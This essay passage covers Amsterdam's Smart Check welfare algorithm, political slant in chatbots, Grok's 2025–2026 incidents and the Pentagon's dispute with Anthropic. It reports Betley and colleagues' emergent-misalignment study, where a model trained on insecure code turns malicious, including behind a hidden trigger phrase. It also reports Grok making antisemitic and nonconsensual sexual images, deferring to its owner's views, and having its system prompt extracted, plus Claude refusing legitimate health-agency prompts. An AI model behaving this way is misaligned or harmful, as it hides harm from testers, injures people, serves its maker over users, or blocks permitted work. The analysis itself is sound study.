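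The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which is unsurprising given that more than half the cases in the training data were suspicious. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but a low one does not obviously explain why the bias reversed. Perhaps the new applicants differed from the people in the training data, so a correction that worked for the training data went too far for them, though nobody has shown this.

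The city's summary on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It states that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about performance is hard to believe, because Lighthouse Reports reached the opposite conclusion from counts that city officials produced themselves. Calling the bias analysis inconclusive may be fair. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women were 22 percent higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 of them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model made more mistakes overall.

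### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted more time, perhaps twelve months, to improve it. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

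The city said the model failed because the team could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. Probably no system could meet that standard. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because it can only really be established after it has happened. Amsterdam's caseworkers would have failed the same test, since the city had already measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals. Yet when the city stopped the pilot, it gave the screening back to them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it.

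There was still a reason to hold the model to a higher standard than the caseworkers, because adopting it would have exposed people to a new risk in return for benefits that the pilot had failed to find. De Zwart made a similar argument when he advised the city to stop, about three weeks before Groot Wassink's announcement. This justifies rejecting Smart Check, but it doesn't excuse the city for leaving the old bias alone.

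### What welfare recipients could change

Amsterdam's Participation Council represented people on welfare. It had up to fifteen members, with at least a third of the seats for welfare recipients and the rest for organisations that represented them. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), a city ordinance, gave the Council the power to offer advice whether or not anyone had asked for it. The mayor and aldermen had to consider that advice explicitly, but they did not have to follow it.

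City staff presented Smart Check to the Council in the autumn of 2021. Members objected to inputs such as year of birth, because they thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They also objected to the whole project, writing in March 2022 that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing so many people's personal data to find them was disproportionate. They complained that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control, and advised it to stop the experiment.

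The 3 percent figure is plausible. If caseworkers flag 7 percent of people for investigation and fewer than half of those investigations find a problem, then they find problems with less than 3.5 percent of people. Some of those problems are innocent mistakes, though caseworkers may also miss some fraud.

The team removed age and reduced the number of inputs at the Council's suggestion, but only because officials agreed with those changes. They rejected the Council's main advice and went ahead with the tests, and the Council stopped taking part. De Koning doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group". That may be true, but the remark suggests that officials wanted help with the model and had no plan for what to do if the Council said no. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the Council had opposed the pilot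 partly because the computer system might discriminate. When asked about discrimination by caseworkers, she said the Council had always pointed that out too.

Individual applicants had other remedies, including complaints, objections and appeals, but the Council could not take part in these. Like Loomis's right to correct his answers, these remedies did little to help applicants challenge the design itself, including the choice of fairness measure. They may also do little to reassure people, since a study of benefit recipients described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change recipients' basic rejection of it.

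The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, not long after the pilot. It explained in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly. No evidence links the decision to Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a replacement, which can also only advise. The mayor and aldermen appoint its members, and former members of the old Council cannot join, which the city says gives other people a turn. Under an amendment, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), only six of up to twelve seats must go to welfare recipients or their representatives.

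### Looking for fraud in the first place

The Participation Council and the designers were partly arguing about different decisions. The designers asked how to distribute wrongful investigations fairly, while the Council asked whether a computer should search applications for signs of wrongdoing at all, which can't be settled by measuring fairness. O'Sullivan argues that a statistically fair system can still be predatory if the policy behind it is punitive. A model that led investigators to needlessly visit the homes of 15 percent of every group would be terrible, even though it would be perfectly equal by the city's measure.

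De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it. This algorithm could use much of the same data and the same kind of model, and mistakes would usually do less harm, since the worst result might be an unnecessary letter. Weerts suggested that focusing on preventing fraud might be better. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the real problems were the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the city's distrust of people on welfare.

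The city could reply that it has to check applications somehow, because not everyone who applies is entitled to welfare and overpayments leave people in debt. This is a good argument for checking but a weaker one for scoring every applicant, and it doesn't settle how intrusive the checks should be. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but bothered far more people than Smart Check would have.

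The city did not have a free choice either. A spokesperson told the reporters that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". If so, legislators in The Hague who had never heard of Smart Check made some of the most important choices about it. The designers could choose who would bear the algorithm's mistakes, but they could do little about what happened to people whose own mistakes the investigators found.

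### Whether openness shared the power

Josh Simons, a political theorist who became a Labour member of the UK parliament, argues in his book *Algorithms for the People* that designing an algorithm can be good for democracy. His reason, as summarised in a review in Boston Review (2024), is that an institution that builds an algorithm has to state goals and priorities it used to leave implicit, and people can then disagree about them openly.

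While building Smart Check, its welfare algorithm, Amsterdam had to define a wrongful investigation and decide who should bear the risk of one. Officials also collected figures on which people their caseworkers wrongly flagged. Because the city shared its model, reporters could find a bias against parents that the city had not looked for.

The open disagreement mostly came too late or in the wrong place. Elected members of the city council first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, after years of work and in the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) reports a similar problem in Utrecht, where the city council hears about algorithms only in outline, and lists this among the causes of poor control there. IJmker also thought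 that Amsterdam's many protocols had obscured the political questions, such as what kinds of profiling are justified, which she called "something you cannot put into a checkbox". Simons anticipates this problem when he warns that algorithms force people to express their reasoning in technical, quantitative terms. He also wants participation in decisions at every step. Amsterdam did not try that, so the case does not refute him, but it does show that a city can make its choices explicit without giving anyone else a say in them.

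The reviewer in Boston Review thinks Simons sometimes misidentifies the source of the danger. Decisions about poor families mattered just as much when people made them without software, and the reviewer thinks algorithms reveal those stakes without raising them. Simons compares an American child welfare algorithm with an imaginary caseworker who is empathetic and well informed about racism, but real caseworkers have good and bad days, and some search family homes without a warrant. Keeping an old system is also a political choice. The reviewer thinks the main obstacle to democratic control is an economic order driven by profit.

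Much of this fits Amsterdam. Long before Smart Check, investigators had their powers and welfare recipients were under suspicion. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off benefits to Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She had to go to court to get the decision reversed. The point about profit fits less well, since city staff built Smart Check and the only outside contract in the city's estimate was Deloitte's. Simons is right that scale matters here, as it does with COMPAS, because Smart Check would have scored every welfare applicant in the city.

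Openness also made it easier for the city to stop Smart Check. Groot Wassink had promised a fair model and would have had to defend the pilot's figures before the council. Without those figures, the city might have gone on using the system for years, as others had done with worse ones. But the criticism he feared was from other politicians. The city had carried on when welfare recipients told it to stop twenty months earlier.

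Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), which explains the city's rules on public participation, describes participation as political because it shifts control to varying degrees. Participation in Smart Check shifted very little control. The city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* (openresearch.amsterdam) advises staff to be clear from the start about what citizens may influence, and acknowledges that the final decision will sometimes go against citizens' wishes. This is honest, but officials still decide how much of their power to share. In Pettit's terms, influence that depends on officials' goodwill does little to control their power.

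A stronger arrangement might have let the Participation Council block a live pilot, but taxpayers and future applicants also have an interest in how the city checks claims, and fifteen appointed members cannot speak for all of them. The elected city council has more right to speak for them. It could have voted on the fairness measure, or on whether to build the model at all, before the work began. Instead, its members agreed in April 2024 to end Smart Check, almost five months after Groot Wassink had stopped it.

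## Language models and the views of the companies that make them

Amsterdam's officials could list all fifteen inputs to Smart Check and see how much each added to an applicant's score. Nobody can do that for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its makers gradually adjust billions of numbers during training, and no single number determines its answer to a question about the death penalty. The makers still affect that answer through choices they make at several stages, often without anyone thinking of those choices as political.

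### Where the choices enter

To build a language model, a company first collects text, mostly from the web. Its staff decide which sites, books and languages to include and what to filter out. They train the model to predict the next word in this text, adjusting its internal numbers slightly after each round of predictions. This stage, called pre-training, can take months on thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which will continue any text in roughly the same style but is not yet much use as an assistant.

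Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into a chatbot. Staff or contractors write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Other people then compare several of the model's answers to the same question and choose the best, and the training makes answers like it more likely. Companies now leave much of this judging to other AI models, which are faster and cheaper. Somebody still has to write guidelines that tell the judges, human or AI, what a good answer looks like. Where the guidelines don't mention politics, the judges' own preferences may influence which answers they choose.

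Several companies also write a specification, a document describing how the model should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs, so outsiders can read them as political documents. A specification affects a model only once the company uses it, usually to write training examples or instruct the judges.

The company's last choices take effect during the conversation. Before the model processes a question, the company's software adds instructions called the system prompt, which the user normally doesn't see. It may contain the date, a request to be brief, or a rule about contested subjects. The software may also add notes from the user's earlier conversations and pages from a web search.

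| What the makers decide | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|
| Text for pre-training | Training a new model, often for months |
| Example answers and ratings | Further training, usually for days or weeks |
| Specification | Minutes to edit, but usually further training before the edit has any effect |
| System prompt | Minutes |
| Search and memory | A change to the software around the model, often quick |

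Someone who can edit a chatbot's system prompt can, within minutes, change how it answers millions of people without their knowledge. But the model already has leanings from its training. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral accounts of historical events along with the conflicting views of different countries. Simple prompts meant to reduce bias did little to stop the models from favouring some countries' versions.

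### Nineteen models and 3,991 people

Researchers have mostly measured a model's politics by giving it a questionnaire. The answers can change with small changes in wording, and people rarely give chatbots questionnaires in ordinary use. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic method in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked a model to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden, in a prompt that didn't mention politics or opinions. They then gave the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

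They repeated this for 3,991 politically relevant people and 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They used whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) each model supported. They labelled the people using 61 tags, such as support for human rights or hostility to the European Union, and compared the average ratings for each tag.

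The biggest difference among the models ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. A model's position depended partly on the language of the question and on where its maker was based. In Chinese, the models gave noticeably lower ratings to people critical of China. American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably, while Chinese models working in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably.

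Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated people associated with inclusion, equality and the environment more highly, while Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave higher ratings to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was closer to China and Russia, and Alibaba's was closer to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for the local market and Alibaba for an international one.

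The title claims more than the study can support, because Buyl and colleagues did not measure the creators' ideology. They compared the models with what people generally assume about Google, Musk or China. Some results fit those assumptions poorly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's, but most people would not have grouped the companies' leaders that way.

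The study also can't show whether a model's views come from its training text or from its makers' deliberate choices. A Chinese model might describe an official favorably because most Chinese text about the official is favorable, because its makers removed critical text, or because they rewarded loyal answers in post-training. Buyl and colleagues argue that language alone cannot explain the differences between regions, so design choices must matter. That is probably right, but they count the selection of text as a design choice, and an engineer may select text only because it is plentiful and cheap. They did not try to identify causes, since most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

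### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the chatbot its maker built from it can help narrow down the cause. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* for seven pairs of small models, four Chinese, two American and one French. They wrote 79 stories about conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has strayed into its airspace. They asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and also which had acted less justifiably, swapped the countries' roles, and kept the 31 stories in which the answers were mostly consistent.

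Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most. The base model was close to even between China and other countries, but after post-training the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the answers towards China if the company was Chinese and away from it if the company was Western.

This is good evidence that post-training made Qwen favour China, but the general pattern is less certain. If each model were equally likely to shift in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight, though a test that accounted for the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence. Of the four Chinese chatbots, only Qwen clearly ended up favouring China. A model can also move away from China without favouring its own country. The model from the French company Mistral leaned against France in English and favoured it only when the questions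 were in French.

Bladon and Bent call six of the base models near-neutral, but this is generous, since the least neutral of them preferred the other country to China by about two to one. They acknowledge that a base model may have leanings that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Even if post-training is the source, the companies may not have intended the result, because raters in Hangzhou and raters in California may just prefer different answers.

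### How far the models lean in American politics

Most measurements of slant since 2025 have concerned the United States, where President Trump signed an executive order calling for AI models to be neutral and nonpartisan. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. According to Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture*, raters of all parties thought answers without a slant were better than slanted ones, even those slanted towards their own side.

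The Washington Post used questions from the same study in June 2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Gemini presented both sides more than 90 percent of the time. The Post limited answers to 30 words, and Anthropic objected that people don't use its products in this way. The limit leaves little room for a second side, but it can't fully explain the one-sided answers, because Gemini had the same limit. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results.

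A company that wants its model to present both sides also has to decide which questions to treat that way. Gemini gave arguments for and against the United States conquering new territory for its resources, and it was the only model to offer an argument in favour. In 2024 it had declined to say whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society.

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) ask models how they would vote on real parliamentary motions and compare the results with how the parties voted. This gives a model's position relative to actual parties, which partly avoids having to define the neutral answer, but it does not establish where a model ought to stand.

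In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, a research group called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races. It demanded one name, told the models not to hedge, let them search the web, and asked about each race three times. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives these counts from Convovo's public data:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
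| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Named a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named a Republican | 29 | 952 |

When the models chose between the main parties, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time. These differences are much bigger than those in the earlier studies, but few voters would have seen them, because Convovo used the API, a direct connection for programmers, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races. Because that test changed two things at once, it is unclear whether Grok's preference came from what it found on the web.

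*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for and read about the Senate races. Grok's sources were not obviously Republican, and it often used the New York Times.

Real users got much milder answers. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users asked about their Senate race from their own accounts in the last days before the election, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. Memory shifted the answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift came from what the answers emphasised, so a user who saw only one version would have had trouble noticing it. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

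### Grok and its instructions in 2025

Grok is unusual because so many of its failures happened in public. Users of X, Musk's social network, can bring Grok into a discussion by mentioning its account, and everyone can read the reply. In February 2025, users who asked Grok to reveal its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for adding it without approval, and the company removed the instruction.

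On 14 May 2025, Grok's replies about baseball salaries, software and other unrelated subjects began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often posted about the supposed persecution of white people there. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got an answer about white genocide. Some replies attributed the claim to instructions from Grok's creators. Those replies were weak evidence by themselves, since chatbots' accounts of their own workings are often false, but xAI soon confirmed that the instructions existed.

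xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's normal review. xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

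People noticed the change because whoever made it did it badly, and the new instruction affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, a political answer would have fit the question, and most people who asked would have had no reason to suspect an edit.

The antisemitic posts came on 8 July, a few days after Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes how it also spread conspiracy theories about Jewish people. Because xAI now published its prompts, users could look for a cause, and they found a new instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could support them well. The company deleted the instruction and many of the posts.

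Four days later xAI apologised and gave a different explanation, that a software update had restored old instructions for 16 hours. Under these instructions, Grok was to be unafraid of offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so when users posted extremist material, Grok imitated it. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That may well be true of the immediate cause, but none of the instructions it quoted mentioned Jews or Hitler. The model must have learned the material during training, and the instructions made it much more likely to produce it.

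The explanation also exposed a weakness in publishing prompts. xAI eventually blamed different lines from the one outsiders had found and criticised. A published prompt is useful only if it is the one running, and outsiders usually can't check that. In Convovo's test in October 2026, each request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove, which is room for roughly 900 words of instructions.

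The third episode began the day after the antisemitic posts, when xAI released Grok 4. Users noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts on the subject. The programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and the app's log of the model's steps showed a search of Musk's posts for words such as "Gaza". Willison checked the system prompt and found no instruction to do this.

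Willison's best guess was that training had linked Grok to xAI and xAI to Musk, so when asked for its own opinion, the model looked for Musk's. xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and had searched for what xAI or Musk thought, to stay in line with the company. xAI then edited the prompt to tell Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

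Techdirt treats this as the decisive evidence, more revealing than the antisemitic posts. The evidence does not show that Musk or anyone else asked for this behavior, and xAI's account is plausible. Even so, the behavior gave Musk an unusual influence over Grok. If he had changed his mind about a war and posted about it, Grok's answers might have changed that afternoon without anyone at xAI changing the model. People found out only because the app displayed the searches.

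### Grok in 2026

At the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, Grok edited photographs to undress people who had not consented, including children. Techdirt recounts that Musk at first joined in by asking Grok to put him in a bikini, and later warned that people who misused it would "suffer consequences". In July 2026, when several people were already suing xAI over such images, the company sued one of its own users. Around the start of December, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the companies ignored warnings from staff.

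Musk's warning relies on the same idea as Chomsky's hammer example, that responsibility lies with whoever uses the tool. The idea is less convincing for Grok. A hammer's maker can't control how it is used after it is sold, but xAI could have set Grok to refuse such requests or blocked them with a filter. If the allegation about staff warnings is true, people at the company also knew what Grok was doing. That would not excuse the users, since several people can be responsible for the same image.

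### Answers the makers did not want

Musk advertises Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, but for much of its existence it has contradicted him. While Musk was working for Trump, Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that Grok had answered a question about the worst president ever by citing Trump's score of 10.92 out of 100 in a survey of experts. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by the software company Promptfoo, found that Grok 4 was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model tested. Hall and his co-authors found that Americans who rated the major models available by late summer 2025, weeks after the "MechaHitler" posts, saw Grok as the most left-leaning.

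Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya with Christian values and conservative principles. In the Washington Post's test, however, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The Post does not explain why. One possibility is that a small company that builds on another company's model inherits that company's choices and has too little money or data to train them away.

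These results, and some from Chinese models, count against a simple reading of Buyl and colleagues' title. DeepSeek's model produced an argument against the death penalty in the Post's test, and Americans in Hall's study rated an answer on the same subject from Alibaba's Qwen as clearly left-leaning, even though China is widely believed to execute more people than any other country. Companies may get the answers they want mainly on subjects they check carefully, such as criticism of the Chinese government. On other subjects, the answers may simply depend on the training text and the raters.

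Grok preferred Republican candidates in October 2026. Four months earlier, the Post had found that Grok gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones, although it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. The difference could mean that xAI has become better at making Grok express the views the company wants. But the studies may have measured different things, since a model can make left-wing arguments about taxes and still pick Republicans when it has to choose a candidate. These tests also used the API, where Grok may have different instructions from the version that answers people on X.

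A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues provides evidence that makers can't fully predict what training does. The researchers further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with an undisclosed security hole. The training had nothing to do with politics or morals. Yet on eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20 percent of the retrained model's answers were malicious. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others named leading Nazis as ideal dinner guests. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

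Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security, so the bad code alone was not enough to cause it. A natural interpretation is that the model learned from the original examples to act like someone who would secretly harm the person asking for help, and then acted that way elsewhere. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write bad code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its other answers then became malicious mainly when that phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found very little wrong.

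Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, and other researchers have confirmed that it affects some questions more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get bad answers afterward. The effect therefore depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the new examples. A company that adapts another company's model may know little about that earlier training.

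xAI blamed the July posts on instructions, not training, so Betley and colleagues' result doesn't explain them. But in both cases people asked for something fairly limited, bluntness in one and flawed code in the other, and got a good deal more.

### Values that change after design

Van de Poel and Kroes hold that an object embodies a value only if both its design and its use serve that value. Their account is awkward to apply to the Long Island bridges, and it also gives an odd result for Arya. Gab designed Arya to promote conservative values, but its answers mostly promote other ones, so it does not embody conservatism. It does not embody left-wing values either, because nobody designed it to promote them. Arya's slant would therefore not be an embodied value, even though someone who asks it about taxes gets a slanted answer.

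In 2020 van de Poel adapted the account to AI systems, distinguishing the values that designers intend from those a system embodies and those it realises in use. On this account, an AI system includes the model, the people who run and use the system, the rules they work under, artificial agents, and the technical norms that regulate those agents. Because artificial agents can adapt to their surroundings, the system may lose a value that its designers built in. Van de Poel proposes that designers keep checking which values the system realises and redesign it when they are the wrong ones.

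This describes Grok better than the older account does. On the morning of 14 May 2025, the trained model was presumably the same as the night before, but somebody had changed its prompt, and the review that should have prevented this had failed. A philosopher who examined only the model would have missed both. The comparison with learning systems fits less well, because a chatbot does not usually retrain itself as it talks to people. Grok changed mainly because xAI's staff kept changing it and it read new posts on X.

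Critics of van de Poel's approach object to treating a value as a fixed thing that somebody puts into a machine. They argue that people and technology keep reshaping each other's values, so the embedding is never finished. Grok's behavior in July gives this view some support, because users' posts helped produce its worst answers. But users could not edit the system prompt, and talk of mutual shaping can make it easy to forget that the company could.

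The idea of an embedded choice fits some parts of a language model better than others. It fits the selection of pre-training text, which may affect answers for as long as anyone uses the model. Changing that selection may mean training the model again from the start, much as changing the height of a bridge may mean rebuilding it. The idea fits a system prompt less well, because the makers can withdraw the prompt at any time. They can therefore change a model's behavior briefly and change it back before anyone tests it, which Moses could not do with a bridge. A US appeals court has accepted that a developer's influence over its models can be a security risk.

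Betley and colleagues' experiment suggests that makers have this power but control it imperfectly. A maker may be able to change how a model answers everyone without being able to predict all the changes. A model's slant is therefore weaker evidence of what its maker wanted, much as the height of a bridge was weak evidence of what Moses wanted. This is little comfort to the people who depend on the answers, since they are exposed to the maker's mistakes as well as its intentions.

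Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that self-learning systems are already harder to control than older technology, and that giving them moral reasoning of their own could produce more unintended consequences. He therefore rejects teaching a model to reason well about morals as a way to make its makers' instructions matter less. He would rather keep people in control through careful experiments and a set of "meta-values" governing how such systems may change.

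Those experiments would require access to the prompts, the training data and the records of what changed, and at most companies only employees have all three. Outsiders discovered what had happened to Grok from irrelevant replies, Nazi slogans and a visible search log. A small, consistent slant in its answers about taxes would have left none of these clues.

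## The US government's dispute with Anthropic over influence on its models

The US military could inspect Claude and bargain with its maker, Anthropic, which people who depend on a language model can seldom do. In 2026 the military still concluded that Anthropic had too much power over it. In the lawsuits that followed, both sides had to explain what a company can do to a model after handing it over.

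### From a contract to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials who wanted Claude on a new military platform told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

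Anthropic gave different reasons for its positions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. This is a claim about the product that testing could in principle settle. One of its arguments about surveillance was that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. This is a political judgement about the law and does not depend on how reliable Claude is.

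Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the clause within three days. That label bars a supplier from national security systems because it might tamper with them. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

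Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for this ban. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who called Anthropic a "hostile party". On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft of a contract, "I think we are very close here."

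The Pentagon used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
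| Result | Anthropic won, 27 August 2026 | Pentagon won 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

### What Anthropic could do to the Pentagon's Claude

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Whether Anthropic could do so depends on how it restricts Claude. It restricts the commercial version by training the model to avoid some tasks, running software that monitors for harmful use and sometimes intervenes, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy.

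Two of Anthropic's means of influence, its monitoring software and its usage policy, gave it little control over Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot affect what the model does. The usage policy is a contract term that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing, and the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

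Anthropic's remaining means of influence is training, which ends before the Pentagon receives the model. By Anthropic's undisputed account, a deployed Claude model does not change, and the company cannot alter it or shut it down. Its lawyers told the appeals court that there is no "kill switch", according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026). To change anything, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test the replacement, partly with prompts that imitate real tasks, and officials decide whether to install it. xAI could change Grok's instructions overnight, but Anthropic, like the builder of a bridge, could not change what it had handed over, although the Pentagon will soon want another model.

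Training can still interfere with a government's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, and a model trained this way might well refuse a legitimate question about a dangerous virus, though the ruling does not describe the prompts.

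By the summer of 2026 the government no longer defended Michael's main warning. It offered no evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a model in use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It still worried about future versions. Its lawyers wrote that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery so that the model followed the company's views on morals and policy. This is a good description of an embedded choice. Lin also took the lawyers' argument as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

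The worry has some technical basis, given the hidden trigger phrase in Betley and colleagues' experiment. But the government gave Lin no evidence that its own tests would miss such a change, and the same worry applies to every company that sells it a language model.

Anthropic made concessions too. It agreed that it trains restrictions into Claude. Amodei said publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

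### The two rulings

Lin ruled that the designation under the 2010 law was illegal on several grounds. She wrote that Congress had been worried about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found that the government had punished the company for its speech. Michael's memo was good evidence of this, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised the risk. Meanwhile, the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newest model, Mythos, and Lin thought this was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage.

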